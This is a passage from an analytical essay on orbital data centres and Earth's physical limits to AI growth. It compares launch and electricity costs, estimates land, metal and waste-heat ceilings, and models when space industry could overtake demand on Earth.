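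Forethought then compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. Every row includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware.

| Data centre | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
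| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centres break even at a launch cost of roughly $100 per kilogram. But chips account for about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre on Earth, so free sunlight can reduce only the remaining third. At $100 per kilogram, the saving over a grid-connected data centre is 7%, which a modest error elsewhere in the estimate could reverse.

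Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested several such errors. One pointed out that the estimate allows only about $4 per watt for the rest of the satellite, including thrusters, laser links, assembly and testing. The reader thought this was about a hundred times cheaper than suppliers offer now. Doubling that allowance would add $4 billion per gigawatt and make orbit more expensive than the grid. Another reader thought Forethought's estimate of $2.5–3 billion per gigawatt for cooling on Earth was several times too high, citing a study that estimated $0.7 billion, but still agreed that cooling would not make orbital data centres uneconomic. Other corrections favour space. For example, a solar-powered data centre on Earth needs extra panels for winter, and Forethought's author accepted that this makes the alternatives on the ground look worse.

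Nishball and colleagues are much less optimistic about present costs. For a 30-kilowatt cluster deployed in 2026, they estimate that each chip costs $10.91 an hour in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, after allowing for failures and radiation. Launch is the largest cost, but the satellite's short life also matters, because its owner has to recover the cost of the panels and radiators in five years, while the owner of a building on Earth can spread its costs over 15. In their main projection, the gap shrinks to about 30% by the early 2030s and closes around 2040. If building on the ground becomes much harder, the gap nearly closes by the early 2030s.

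The satellite analyst Glenn Canales reaches a similar view of present costs. Four independent models put orbital computing at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, who expects a pilot fleet at most. (Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence.)

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that most of today's extra cost comes from launch and from satellite parts that are not yet mass-produced. Both costs could fall quickly if SpaceX learns to reuse all of Starship, and it has made progress since Forethought wrote in May. Starship flights in September and November each put 26 Starlink satellites in orbit, and mechanical arms at the Texas launch site have caught a returning ship, though the booster on that flight exploded. Reusing a ship cheaply many times is harder, because its heat shield has to survive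 re-entry without expensive repairs.

A company facing a five-year wait for a grid connection may pay extra for an orbital data centre to start sooner, and SpaceX might accept early losses to secure the market while it has the only cheap heavy rocket. Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. The forecast for the 2030s is far less certain, because it depends on cheap launches and a flight rate that no rocket has come close to.

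### How many launches it would take

A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 gigawatts, so one gigawatt takes about 8,300 satellites. The number of launches depends on how much each satellite weighs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 Starship launches carry about 4 gigawatts. At 150 tonnes a launch, that is about 41 tonnes per megawatt, or 5 tonnes for a 120-kilowatt satellite like AI1. Nishball and colleagues' launch costs imply 3.5 to 4.5 tonnes per satellite at today's prices, so 5 tonnes is a reasonable estimate, though perhaps a little high.

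One Starship could then carry 30 satellites, or 3.6 megawatts. A gigawatt would take about 280 launches and the full fleet about 33,000. Because each satellite lasts about five years, the fleet also stops growing once SpaceX is launching only enough to replace those that wear out:

largest fleet = satellites launched each year × years each one lasts

| Starship launches a year | Power added a year | Largest fleet, at five years' life |
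|---|---|---|
| 145 (the number US authorities have approved) | 0.5 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slow scenario for 2031) | 4 GW | 20 GW |
| 6,700 (enough to maintain a million satellites) | 24 GW | 120 GW |
| 8,760 (one an hour) | 32 GW | 158 GW |
| 27,800 (enough to add 100 GW a year) | 100 GW | 500 GW |

SpaceX expects a later version of Starship to carry 200 tonnes. That payload would raise the power figures in the first, second and fourth rows by a third, and cut the number of launches in the other two rows by a quarter.

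SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts a year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year". If that means fewer than 10,000, each launch would have to carry more than 10 megawatts, nearly three times the estimate here. Even if each launch carried 200 tonnes, the satellites would have to weigh half as much per kilowatt as estimated here.

Forethought's fast scenario has more than 10,000 launches in 2028 and up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. A forum reader noted that for this, SpaceX would have to increase its launch rate about fiftyfold in two years with an experimental rocket. The slow scenario, in which Starship can fly often by mid-2030 and the first 4 gigawatts reach orbit in 2031, looks more realistic, but it would still need more than seven times the approved number of launches.

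If AI's power use reaches about 64 gigawatts in January 2029 and keeps doubling every 13 months, it would rise by 57 gigawatts over the following year. Putting the data centres for all of that growth in orbit would take about 16,000 launches that year, or 44 a day.

### What moves off Earth and what stays

A full fleet of 120 gigawatts would take about 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity demand a year off Earth, three times what the world's data centres used in 2024. It would also save land. By Forethought's figures, solar farms supplying that much power would take up 6,000 to 12,000 square kilometres. The waste heat would go straight into space. Saving water matters less, because Forethought expects data centres to use only a small share of US water even if they grow a hundredfold.

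Data centres launched from Earth would still need chip factories on Earth. Nishball and colleagues calculate that the chips for one gigawatt take about 354,000 silicon wafers, counting memory and packaging. Elon Musk plans a chip plant in Texas called Terafab, which would draw more than 10 gigawatts, with 80% of the computing power it produces going to space. At its full planned size of a million wafers a month, it could make chips for about 34 gigawatts a year. SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take the output of three such plants.

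Each launch also burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, roughly 1,000 tonnes of it methane and the rest liquid oxygen. An efficient gas power station could generate about 8 gigawatt-hours from that methane. The satellites on board would generate as much in three months, so the methane is equivalent to about 5% of the electricity they produce in five years. This excludes the energy needed to make and chill the oxygen and to build the satellites. The return is good, but the methane comes from gas wells on Earth and the electricity powers chips in orbit.

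Orbital data centres would move some of the environmental damage to the upper atmosphere. Replacing a million 5-tonne satellites every five years means about a million tonnes of hardware leaving orbit each year, and most of its metal would burn up if SpaceX disposes of it by re-entry. Researchers at University College London estimate that a fleet of this size could increase emissions from launches and re-entries 70 to 150 times, which could harm the ozone layer. The FCC said that launch emissions were outside its remit and that concerns about re-entry were speculative. Forethought finds that building and replacing an orbital fleet emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than running the same data centres from a gas-fired grid, but only 2 to 5 times less than running them on solar farms with some gas backup. Data centres that run entirely on renewable power would be cleaner than either.

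How much orbital data centres would reduce electricity demand on Earth also depends on whether chips or power and permits are scarcer. Nishball and colleagues think chips will be scarcer than power for the next few years. In that case, every chip in orbit is one that a data centre on Earth doesn't get, so Earth saves the electricity it would have used. If power and permits on Earth become the bottleneck, companies would fill every site they can get on the ground and launch the remaining chips. The load from data centres on Earth would then be as large as it would have been without the launches, and factories would also have to build the satellites and rockets. Musk's argument for orbital computing assumes this second case.

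### Why the fleet can't outgrow industry on Earth

An orbital data centre can't use its electricity to build more satellites, because the power stays in orbit and only information comes down. Selling that information can pay for more satellites, but factories on Earth still have to make them.

Satellite and rocket output can rise very quickly at first because it starts so small. Going from 145 launches a year to 27,800 takes fewer than eight doublings. During that time the fleet could grow faster than the rest of the economy by taking a rising share of the world's chips, metal and factory space. Once that share is large, the fleet can grow no faster than the industry that supplies it. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would require about 4 million tonnes of satellites and 125 million tonnes of propellant each year, and doubling the rate would double both.

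Very fast growth might delay the move to orbit. Forethought suggests in its newsletter that advanced AI could speed up the transition, but that pressure to expand quickly might also lead companies to burn more of Earth's oil and gas first. Gas turbines on the ground don't have to be launched, and their electricity can power steelworks as well as data centres.

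## What AI growth takes from Earth: energy, land, heat and materials

Even if orbital data centres succeed, almost every AI chip running in the next few years will draw its power on the ground. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts.

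Growth of 17% a year would double data centres' electricity use every four and a half years, while the power that AI chips need doubles about every 13 months. The total grows more slowly because AI is only part of it. AI chips needed about 10 gigawatts in January 2026. At one doubling every 13 months, that demand grows by about 9 gigawatts in a year, which is 16% of data centres' 55-gigawatt total, so AI could account for almost all the growth. The total grows faster as AI's share rises. If AI needs 64 gigawatts in January 2029 and everything else still needs 45, data centres will reach the IEA's 2030 figure about a year early.

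*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) attributes 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 to AI, but its data cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. The world's power stations generate about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 3,500 gigawatts. Six doublings would take data centres from 55 gigawatts to 3,520, about as much electricity as the whole world now generates. That would take 27 years if their use grew 17% a year, or six and a half years if it doubled every 13 months.

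Water use is also small on a world scale. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it used. If every data centre did this, they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres in 2025, compared with the roughly 4,000 people withdraw from rivers, lakes and wells each year. But a one-gigawatt site cooled this way would evaporate about 35 million litres a day, roughly what 200,000 people use at home. Operators can avoid this by recirculating the water and cooling it with fans and chillers, but that takes more electricity.

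### From computing power to land and metal

Estimating the load on Earth starts with power:

power = compute stock × watts per unit of compute

Epoch AI counts 15 million H100-equivalents, which need just over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls as chips improve.

Land follows from power:

land = power ÷ average watts per square metre

Averaged over nights and cloudy days, a good desert site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Binder's thin-film panel would turn 25% of that into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring would waste a fifth of the result, leaving 40 watts per square metre. Today's solar farms produce less because their panels are less efficient and stand in rows with gaps between them. Forethought's estimate of the land that orbital data centres would save implies 10 to 20 watts per square metre. At that output,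 a gigawatt data centre would need 50 to 100 square kilometres of solar farm, while the data centre itself would fit on a few square kilometres. Each H100-equivalent would need 33 to 67 square metres of solar farm, about the area of a small flat.

The metal needed depends on the design of the power system. Binder's design, which includes solar panels, batteries, converters and cables, needs the following per watt of average power: about 28 grams of iron, 0.9 grams of copper, 0.26 grams of nickel and 3 milligrams of caesium, a soft metal that helps the panels absorb light. Supplying all of today's data centres this way would take about 1.5 million tonnes of iron, 49,000 tonnes of copper and 170 tonnes of caesium. These are minimum figures, because Binder designed every part to last only a year. Equipment built to last for decades is much heavier.

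### How much power the land could supply

Solar panels on all of Earth's land, at 40 watts per square metre, would produce about 6 petawatts, or 6 million gigawatts. Data centres' power use would have to double 17 times to reach that.

This is an extreme ceiling because it assumes that panels cover every farm, forest and city, and that Greenland is as sunny as a desert. Batteries and long cables would also lose some of the power. Covering the oceans with floating panels as well would add less than two doublings.

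A more useful ceiling is the power people could collect without giving up land they want for something else. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) takes its figure from a study by Deng and colleagues of how solar panels, wind turbines and other renewable sources could fit around competing uses of land. The estimate is 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 terawatts (a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts). The range is wide because societies might set aside more or less land for energy, and better solar panels would raise both ends.

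Data centres alone would reach this range after 9 to 11 doublings. Automated industry would reach it much sooner because it starts from a far larger base. People already use about 18 terawatts of energy in all forms. If the economy ran entirely on renewable sources and kept doubling its energy use, it would pass the bottom of the range during the first doubling and the top during the third. Electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers, which might allow one more doubling.

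An estimate of AI's load on Earth therefore needs two starting points. Data centres start at 55 gigawatts and can double many times before their load matters to the planet as a whole. The mines, mills and factories that AI workers might run start at 18 terawatts, more than 300 times as much.

### Which materials run short first

Binder compares the materials his solar power system needs with the world's reserves, the known deposits that companies can mine profitably today. The last column below divides reserves by the amount needed per watt.

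| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 140 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 88.4 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine run out first, after about ten doublings of data-centre demand or two doublings of the world's total energy use. Both go into the light-absorbing layer of one solar panel design. Binder thinks that companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost and that panels without caesium should be possible. Today's silicon panels need neither material.

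Copper is harder to replace because it goes into cables and power converters, which every solar farm needs. Binder says copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but going by his own figures, it would probably happen earlier. Known copper resources, which include deposits too poor to mine at present, total about 1,500 million tonnes, enough for 1.7 petawatts, or panels on a little over a quarter of the land. Reserves of nickel, which is needed mainly for the batteries, would run out before copper reserves.

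Reserves can grow. Shulman points out that, so far, mining companies have met shortages by using more energy and better technology to work poorer ores. But poorer ores also mean digging up more rock. Producing a tonne of copper already requires digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock, and ore half as rich requires twice as much. At present grades, the copper for a one-petawatt system would require about 180 billion tonnes of rock.

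The table understates how scarce these metals would be, because it assumes that no other industry needs them and counts only the first set of equipment. If panels last a year, replacing them in a 100-terawatt system without recycling would take more caesium each year than all known reserves contain.

### Why heat is a different kind of limit

Factories, vehicles and homes eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, as chips do. Earth can shed that heat only by radiating it into space, like a satellite, and the same fourth-power rule applies. If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount.

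Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, gives the figures needed for a rough calculation. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, which reflects 30% and absorbs about 121,500. The 18 terawatts people use are only 0.015% of the sunlight absorbed. The new temperature is then:

new temperature = old temperature × ((absorbed sunlight + added heat) ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

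Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin. It would warm by 0.7°C if people added about 1,200 terawatts of heat, equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Hein and Rudelle use a simpler rule that multiplies 114°C by the added heat as a share of all incoming sunlight. It gives 0.8°C of warming for the same example. They estimate that today's energy use causes 0.012°C of warming, about a hundredth of what greenhouse gases have caused. The heat from today's data centres accounts for about 0.00004°C.

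Both formulas probably understate the warming because they leave out most of the feedbacks that amplify it, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds and the loss of reflective ice. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 extra watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. If waste heat works the same way, about 680 terawatts would be enough for 1°C of warming. Hein and Rudelle's rule gives about 1,500 terawatts, so the limit would arrive roughly one doubling of waste heat sooner.

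The heat added to Earth also depends on the source of the energy. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, explain that fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar panels and wind turbines use energy that was already reaching Earth and would have become heat anyway. Hein and Rudelle also count renewable energy as adding no heat.

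That is a good approximation for wind, but solar panels can add some heat because they are dark. Pale desert sand might reflect 35% of the sunlight and a panel perhaps 10%, so the site absorbs an extra 25% of the light, about as much energy as a 25%-efficient panel turns into electricity. The effect is much smaller over dark ground or ocean. Solar power on a planetary scale would also have a heat limit, though a looser one than nuclear power's.

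### Shulman's case for leaving

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman asks what would finally stop an automated industry from building more robots and solar panels. It might run out of metals or space for panels, or release so much heat that Earth became too warm. The summary published with the interview identifies heat as the hardest limit to engineer around. Better technology can make panels thinner and get metal from poorer ore, but it can't stop used energy from becoming heat. As industry approached that limit, pressure would grow to move it off the planet, starting with computers.

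Shulman thinks AI could grow a great deal on Earth before then. Harvesting 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would provide over a million watts for every person alive. If machines became as energy-efficient as human bodies, that power could run 50,000 AI minds or 10,000 human-sized robots per person.

That budget is 10 to 20 petawatts, which is more than Binder's panels could produce if they covered all the world's land, so a large part of it would have to come from panels at sea. The power also has to come from sunlight collected on Earth, because supplying the same amount with fusion reactors would cause 7 to 13°C of warming by Hein and Rudelle's rule.

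Collecting solar power in space and beaming it down would not solve the problem either. Hein and Rudelle point out that the beamed energy still ends up as heat on Earth, so the computing itself has to move to space, as it would with orbital data centres. Zhu and Zhu call this a "thermal quarantine" but warn that each satellite first has to make up for the heat of its own launch. Its computers would take about five months to use that much energy.

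Engineers could also offset more heat by blocking sunlight. Hein and Rudelle consider a swarm of space mirrors, weighing about 10 million tonnes, that would block 2% of the sunlight reaching Earth. If greenhouse gases had already caused 5°C of warming, the mirrors would roughly double the energy people could safely use.

The pressure to leave also depends on whether companies face a limit or a charge on the heat they release. Heat released in one country warms every other, so a company that can release it for free gains little by moving its factories off Earth. Shulman compares the problem to climate change and suggests that countries might receive heat quotas, perhaps in proportion to their populations. Without a quota or a price, industry could pass a safe level of heat long before its owners had any reason to leave.

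The next table lists the ceilings in order of size. The heat rows use Hein and Rudelle's rule, on the assumption that none of the energy is solar. The 5°C row uses the warming Hein and Rudelle would allow from heat alone if greenhouse gases add 2°C and the total must stay below 7°C.

| Ceiling | Power (terawatts) | Doublings from data centres today | Doublings from all energy use today |
|---|---|---|---|
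| All electricity now generated | 3.5 | 6 | Already passed |
| Renewable energy that fits around other land uses | 23 to 114 | 9 to 11 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Caesium and iodine reserves | 60 to 70 | 10 | 2 |
| Tin reserves | 480 | 13 | 5 |
| Copper reserves | 1,100 | 14 | 6 |
| 1°C of warming from added heat | 1,500 | 15 | 6 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 17 | 8 |
| 5°C of warming from added heat | 7,600 | 17 | 9 |
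| Oceans boil | 220,000 | 22 | 14 |

Data centres are still far from producing dangerous levels of heat, but an automated economy that ran on fusion or fission would reach those levels after energy use doubled six to nine times from today's level.

### Testing the dates

Naudé estimates that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the invention of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He assumes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows almost as fast. He calculates how long energy use would take to rise from 18 terawatts to the 220,000 needed to bring Earth's average temperature to 100°C.

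Naudé multiplies 35% by 0.9, the correlation he assumes between economic growth and energy growth, but he mistakenly divides by the original 35% to get 26 years. Dividing by the 31.5% in his equation gives 30 years.

A correlation is also the wrong number to use, because it measures how closely two quantities move together rather than how much energy use grows with each 1% of economic growth. Hein and Rudelle found from 1960 to 2015 data that output grew as energy use to the power of 1.48, so energy use grew about two-thirds as fast as the economy. That would lengthen Naudé's 30 years to 40. The historical ratio may not last, though. Binder's automated economy makes far more steel and machinery than ours and probably uses more energy for each dollar of output, which would bring the estimate back towards 30 years.

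A bigger problem is where the energy would come from. Naudé counts all of it as new heat and applies the result even to an economy that runs on renewable energy. Solar power collected on Earth couldn't boil the oceans, because 220,000 terawatts is more than all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium couldn't either, since by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures they would supply that much power for about five weeks. Only something like fusion on an enormous scale, or power beamed down from space, could fit his scenario.

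People would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. Hein and Rudelle set their limit at 7°C of total warming because an earlier study found that parts of the world would then become too hot and humid for the human body to cool itself. With their heat allowance and Naudé's 31.5% growth in energy use, warming would reach that limit after about 19 years.

Hein and Rudelle themselves reach a much less alarming conclusion, assuming that the economy grows 1–3% a year, in line with long-term forecasts. They find that at 2%, with the best combination of climate policy and new energy sources, it could grow for another 447 years and become about 7,000 times as large. At 35% a year, it would reach the same size in 30 years. If new energy sources fail, leaving only renewables, the economy can grow only 14-fold in their model, even with strong climate policy. That takes 134 years at 2% and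 nine at 35%.

Nachtrieb and Smith find that Earth would reach boiling point in 67 years. They take the recent 15% yearly growth in data centres' electricity use and apply it to all the energy people use, though data centres account for a tiny part of it. If data centres alone grew 15% a year, they would take about 100 years to release enough heat. The two authors also project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but the growth rates in their model, 15% for AI and 2% for the rest, put that in the mid-2050s. (Smith works for Blue Origin, which wants to launch orbital data centres, but the paper's arithmetic is easy to check.)

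Zhu and Zhu argue that heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. They give no figure for the limit, and their graphs are sketches, so the claim is hard to test as stated. If data centres' power demand kept doubling every 13 months and none of the power came from the Sun, their heat would warm Earth by 1°C in about 16 years. But their demand would pass the world's present electricity output after six and a half years, so a shortage of power stations would probably slow the growth first.

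They also suggest AI could reduce total heat by making the economy less wasteful. For example, better routes for the world's cargo ships could save far more fuel than the computers planning them use. They accept that cheaper output tends to increase demand until the saving disappears, so they want governments to cap total heat at today's level. That cap is much stricter than physically necessary, since today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree.

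The dates in these papers vary mostly because they assume different growth rates. Going from 1°C of warming to boiling oceans takes about seven doublings, or 250 years at 2% annual growth but only 16 at 31.5%. Naudé counts from when superintelligence first exists, which is almost certainly too early, because Binder's fast growth begins only after full automation and the first slow doublings.

### Why local limits come first

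The ceilings in the table are all world totals, but each data centre connects to a particular grid, which may have little power to spare. In Texas, developers have been queuing for grid connections, and the state called a pause in August 2026, when data centres still used less than 2% of the world's electricity.

Data centres also concentrate heat in small areas. Spread over Earth's whole surface, all the energy people use comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. A gigawatt data centre on 5 square kilometres releases 200 watts per square metre, as much as the sunlight falling on a good desert site. This heat has little effect on the planet as a whole, but it might noticeably warm a local river or the air over the nearest town.

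Land follows the same pattern. Solar farms supplying the 64 gigawatts AI may need by January 2029 would cover 3,200 to 6,400 square kilometres, less than 0.005% of the world's land. But developers want flat, sunny land close to power lines, and farmers often want it too. The next few doublings of AI's power use would make this conflict common. At 1 terawatt, the solar farms would cover 50,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, from about the area of Slovakia to about that of Portugal.

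Nachtrieb and Smith expect rising electricity prices to slow the growth of data centres by making AI less profitable. The effect would probably be weak, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. A gigawatt data centre uses about 44 terawatt-hours in five years, which costs about $3.5 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Forethought puts its total cost over those five years at $37.6 billion. If the price of power doubled, the data centre's costs would rise by about 9%, while a household or a farm that pumps its own water would pay twice as much for electricity. The data centre's operator would probably keep buying power, and nearby households and farms would have to use less.

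Governments can protect those neighbours by limiting connections, reserving water or making data centres pay for new power stations. But such limits, like strict permits, may only move the construction elsewhere. Shulman expects some governments to welcome projects that others refuse, because the income would be enormous compared with their current economies. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which has already built large cities by attracting foreign investment.

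## Working out how long Earth carries the load, and what would change the answer

Five numbers are enough for a first estimate. Demand starts at D0 and doubles every Td years, so after t years it is

D = D0 × 2^(t / Td)

Space industry starts later, in year t0, when a seed that can supply S0 begins to work. It doubles every Ts years, so from then on it can supply

S = S0 × 2^((t − t0) / Ts)

Earth has to carry the rest, D − S, and the Earth share is 1 − S/D. To find when space could carry everything, set D equal to S and take the base-2 logarithm of both sides:

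log2(D0) + t/Td = log2(S0) + (t − t0)/Ts

Collecting the terms in t gives the crossing time:

t = (log2(D0/S0) + t0/Ts) ÷ (1/Ts − 1/Td)

The first bracket is the number of doublings by which space industry starts behind demand, because it starts both smaller and later. The second is the number of doublings it gains on demand each year. If space industry doubles no faster than demand, it can catch up only once demand on Earth stops growing.

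### A worked case

This case is an illustration, and its numbers lean in favour of space. Demand starts at the 55 gigawatts that data centres drew in 2025 and doubles every year. The seed supplies one megawatt, starts work in year 3 and doubles every six months, though even doubling once a year was a favourable assumption for a lunar factory. At the NASA design's 17 kilowatts per tonne, the seed would weigh about 60 tonnes.

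Space industry starts 15.7 doublings behind demand and misses six doublings of its own before year 3, so it has 21.7 to make up. It gains one doubling a year on demand, counted from year 0, so it would catch up in year 22. By then demand would be 194 petawatts, more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so growth on Earth has to stop earlier. Solar panels on all the land would supply about 6 petawatts, and demand would reach that after about 17 years. Space industry would then supply 186 terawatts, about 3% of the total.

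If use on Earth then holds flat at 6 petawatts, use in space must double five more times to overtake it, which takes two and a half years. Demand on Earth has been growing for 17 years by then. Earth's share drops below half because the total has grown, but the load on Earth doesn't shrink and the panels still cover all the land.

Limits that people would notice come much sooner. In year 9, demand passes 23 terawatts, the low estimate of the renewable power that fits around other uses of land, while space industry supplies about 3 gigawatts, or 0.01% of demand. When demand passes the high estimate of 114 terawatts in year 11, space industry supplies 0.06%.

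The case is too favorable to space because it treats all of space industry's power as available for AI. The share left after building more power sources is 1 minus the growth rate times the energy payback time. Doubling every six months is a continuous growth rate of 1.39 a year. With a payback time of four months, space industry would use 46% of its power to build more power sources, which would delay its supply of power for AI by almost one doubling.

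It also assumes nearly full closure. An industry supplying 6 petawatts at 17 kilowatts per tonne would weigh about 350 billion tonnes. At 99% closure, Earth would have to make and launch 3.5 billion tonnes of that.

### Changing the numbers

Each row of the table changes only the item listed in the first column. In rows where demand reaches 6 petawatts first, the last column gives the year space matches that amount.

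| Change to the illustration | Largest load on Earth | When | Space catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 petawatts | Year 17 | Year 19 |
| Demand starts at 10 gigawatts | 1.6 petawatts | Year 18 | Year 19 |
| Seed supplies 1 gigawatt | 48 terawatts | Year 11 | Year 12 |
| Seed starts in year 10 | 6 petawatts | Year 17 | Year 26 |
| Space doubles every year | 6 petawatts | Year 17 | Year 35 |
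| Space doubles every year, seed supplies 1 gigawatt | 6 petawatts | Year 17 | Year 26 |
| Space doubles every month | 1 terawatt | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Demand doubles every two years | 4 terawatts | Year 13 | Year 14 |

In the rows where space catches up before Earth fills, the load on Earth peaks a little before the crossing, when the capacity added in space each year equals the yearly increase in demand. Space then meets a fraction Ts/Td of demand, which is one half if space capacity doubles twice as fast as demand.

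The second row starts from the roughly 10 gigawatts that AI chips needed, because other data centres grow much more slowly. That cuts the peak to about a quarter, which is still about 90 times all the energy people use today.

The answer depends most on how quickly space industry doubles. If it doubles every year instead of every six months, the wait after Earth reaches its limit grows from two and a half years to nearly 19 years. The result is also sensitive to demand. If demand doubles every 13 months instead of every 12, space supplies 21% of the total instead of 3% when the total reaches 6 petawatts. Nobody can measure AI's power use well enough to tell a 12-month doubling time from a 13-month one.

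While demand is still growing, each year of delay in starting space industry postpones the point where it catches up with demand by two years, because demand doubles again in the meantime. Once Earth has reached its limit, each year of delay postpones that point by one year.

A gigawatt seed would weigh about 59,000 tonnes. Carrying it to the Moon would take about 1,200 Starship flights, each lifting 200 tonnes to low Earth orbit, which would take seven weeks at one flight an hour. The launches would cost $2.4 trillion at $10,000 per kilogram to orbit. At $100 per kilogram they would cost $24 billion, which a large technology company could pay. The third row therefore depends on cheap launches as well as on a factory that works.

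Orbital data centres launched from Earth make little difference in the illustration. If SpaceX had its full fleet of 120 gigawatts running when demand reached one terawatt, the fleet would delay the load on Earth by about two months. SpaceX has until 2040 to finish the fleet under its licence, and by year 14 the fleet would cover about one part in 7,500 of demand. It would matter much more if growth were far slower than one doubling a year.

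The same calculation can start from the 18 terawatts people use across all forms of energy. If energy use follows Binder's slow first doublings and then doubles every 20 months, it passes 114 terawatts within eight years of full automation and reaches 6 petawatts after 17. A one-megawatt seed of space industry that starts three years after full automation and doubles every six months supplies less than a gigawatt when energy use passes 114 terawatts, and about 6% of the total when energy use reaches 6 petawatts. If the seed doubles once a year, it matches Earth 18 years after Earth reaches its limit.

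### How AI could take resources people already use

The figures so far don't show who loses out while demand grows. If AI's power use doubles every year while the electricity industry grows slowly, AI must take a larger share of what the industry produces.

Suppose the world's power stations, which produce 3,500 gigawatts on average, increase their output by 3% a year, while data centres' use starts at 55 gigawatts and doubles every year. In the first year, data centres take about half the new supply. In the second, they take all of it. In the third, they need 220 more gigawatts but power stations add only 111, so everyone else has to use 3% less than the year before. In the fourth, everyone else has to cut their use by another 10%. These cuts would happen mostly through higher prices, and a doubled electricity price affects a household far more than a data centre.

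The danger is greatest before machines can do physical work. Forethought expects AI to automate thinking tasks first, because companies already have documents and meeting notes that record how office workers do their jobs, while data on manual work is expensive to gather. The AI workforce could then grow rapidly for several years while people still build power stations at the old pace.

Supply grows faster once machines can build things, but Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Some people would gain, since idle factories would start up again, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. The longer run is harder to predict. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would cut the share of income that goes to workers, and that wages could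 rise or fall depending partly on how much natural resources matter to production. The more that land and energy limit output, the larger the share of income that is likely to go to their owners.

If electricity supply follows Binder's transition and data centres double every year, their share of electricity rises from 1.6% to 38% after six and a half years and would be nearly 100% by year 10. A forecast in which AI's power use doubles every year for 17 years therefore also assumes that industry will eventually double about as fast.

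Taking resources from people would speed up the build-out only a little. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, where consumption never falls below today's level, energy output first doubles after 4.1 years if owners reinvest everything they can and after 5.3 years if they reinvest 30%. Both figures assume a half-year construction delay. A government that protected living standards would delay the boom by about a year. Each company would still have a strong incentive to bid for nearby power stations, because a year's delay would put it behind its competitors.

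### Robots that could build on the Moon could also build in Texas

A common argument against quick relief from space is that the same technology would speed up industry on Earth first, because anyone with machines that could copy themselves would put them to work where there are already roads, suppliers and customers. Nobody would wait for industry on the Moon, since countries that held back for even a year would risk falling behind.

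In the model, this makes Td and Ts fall together. If both equal T, the wait between Earth filling up and space matching it is

t0 + T × log2(D0/S0)

With the illustration's starting sizes, the second term is 15.7 doublings. At one doubling a year and a start in year 3, the wait is 19 years. At one doubling a month, with both industries starting at once, it is 16 months. The shorter wait is better only if the load on Earth stays small, but in this case demand on Earth reaches 6 petawatts in less than a year and a half, so people would have almost no time to set rules about land before panels covered it.

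People who expect a fast move to space answer that industry there could grow faster than on Earth. They often discuss a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures much of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury allows five years to turn rock into a working collector, but critics of that figure think machines made by advanced AI might need only days or weeks. Mercury has about 100 trillion times the mass of a million-tonne seed industry, which would need about 47 doublings to match it, or four years at one doubling a month.

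The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on space industry doubling every month. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 47 years. The monthly estimate also leaves out waste heat, and shortages of materials for onboard computers or thrusters could slow growth. Launching even a million-tonne seed would take more than two years at one launch an hour.

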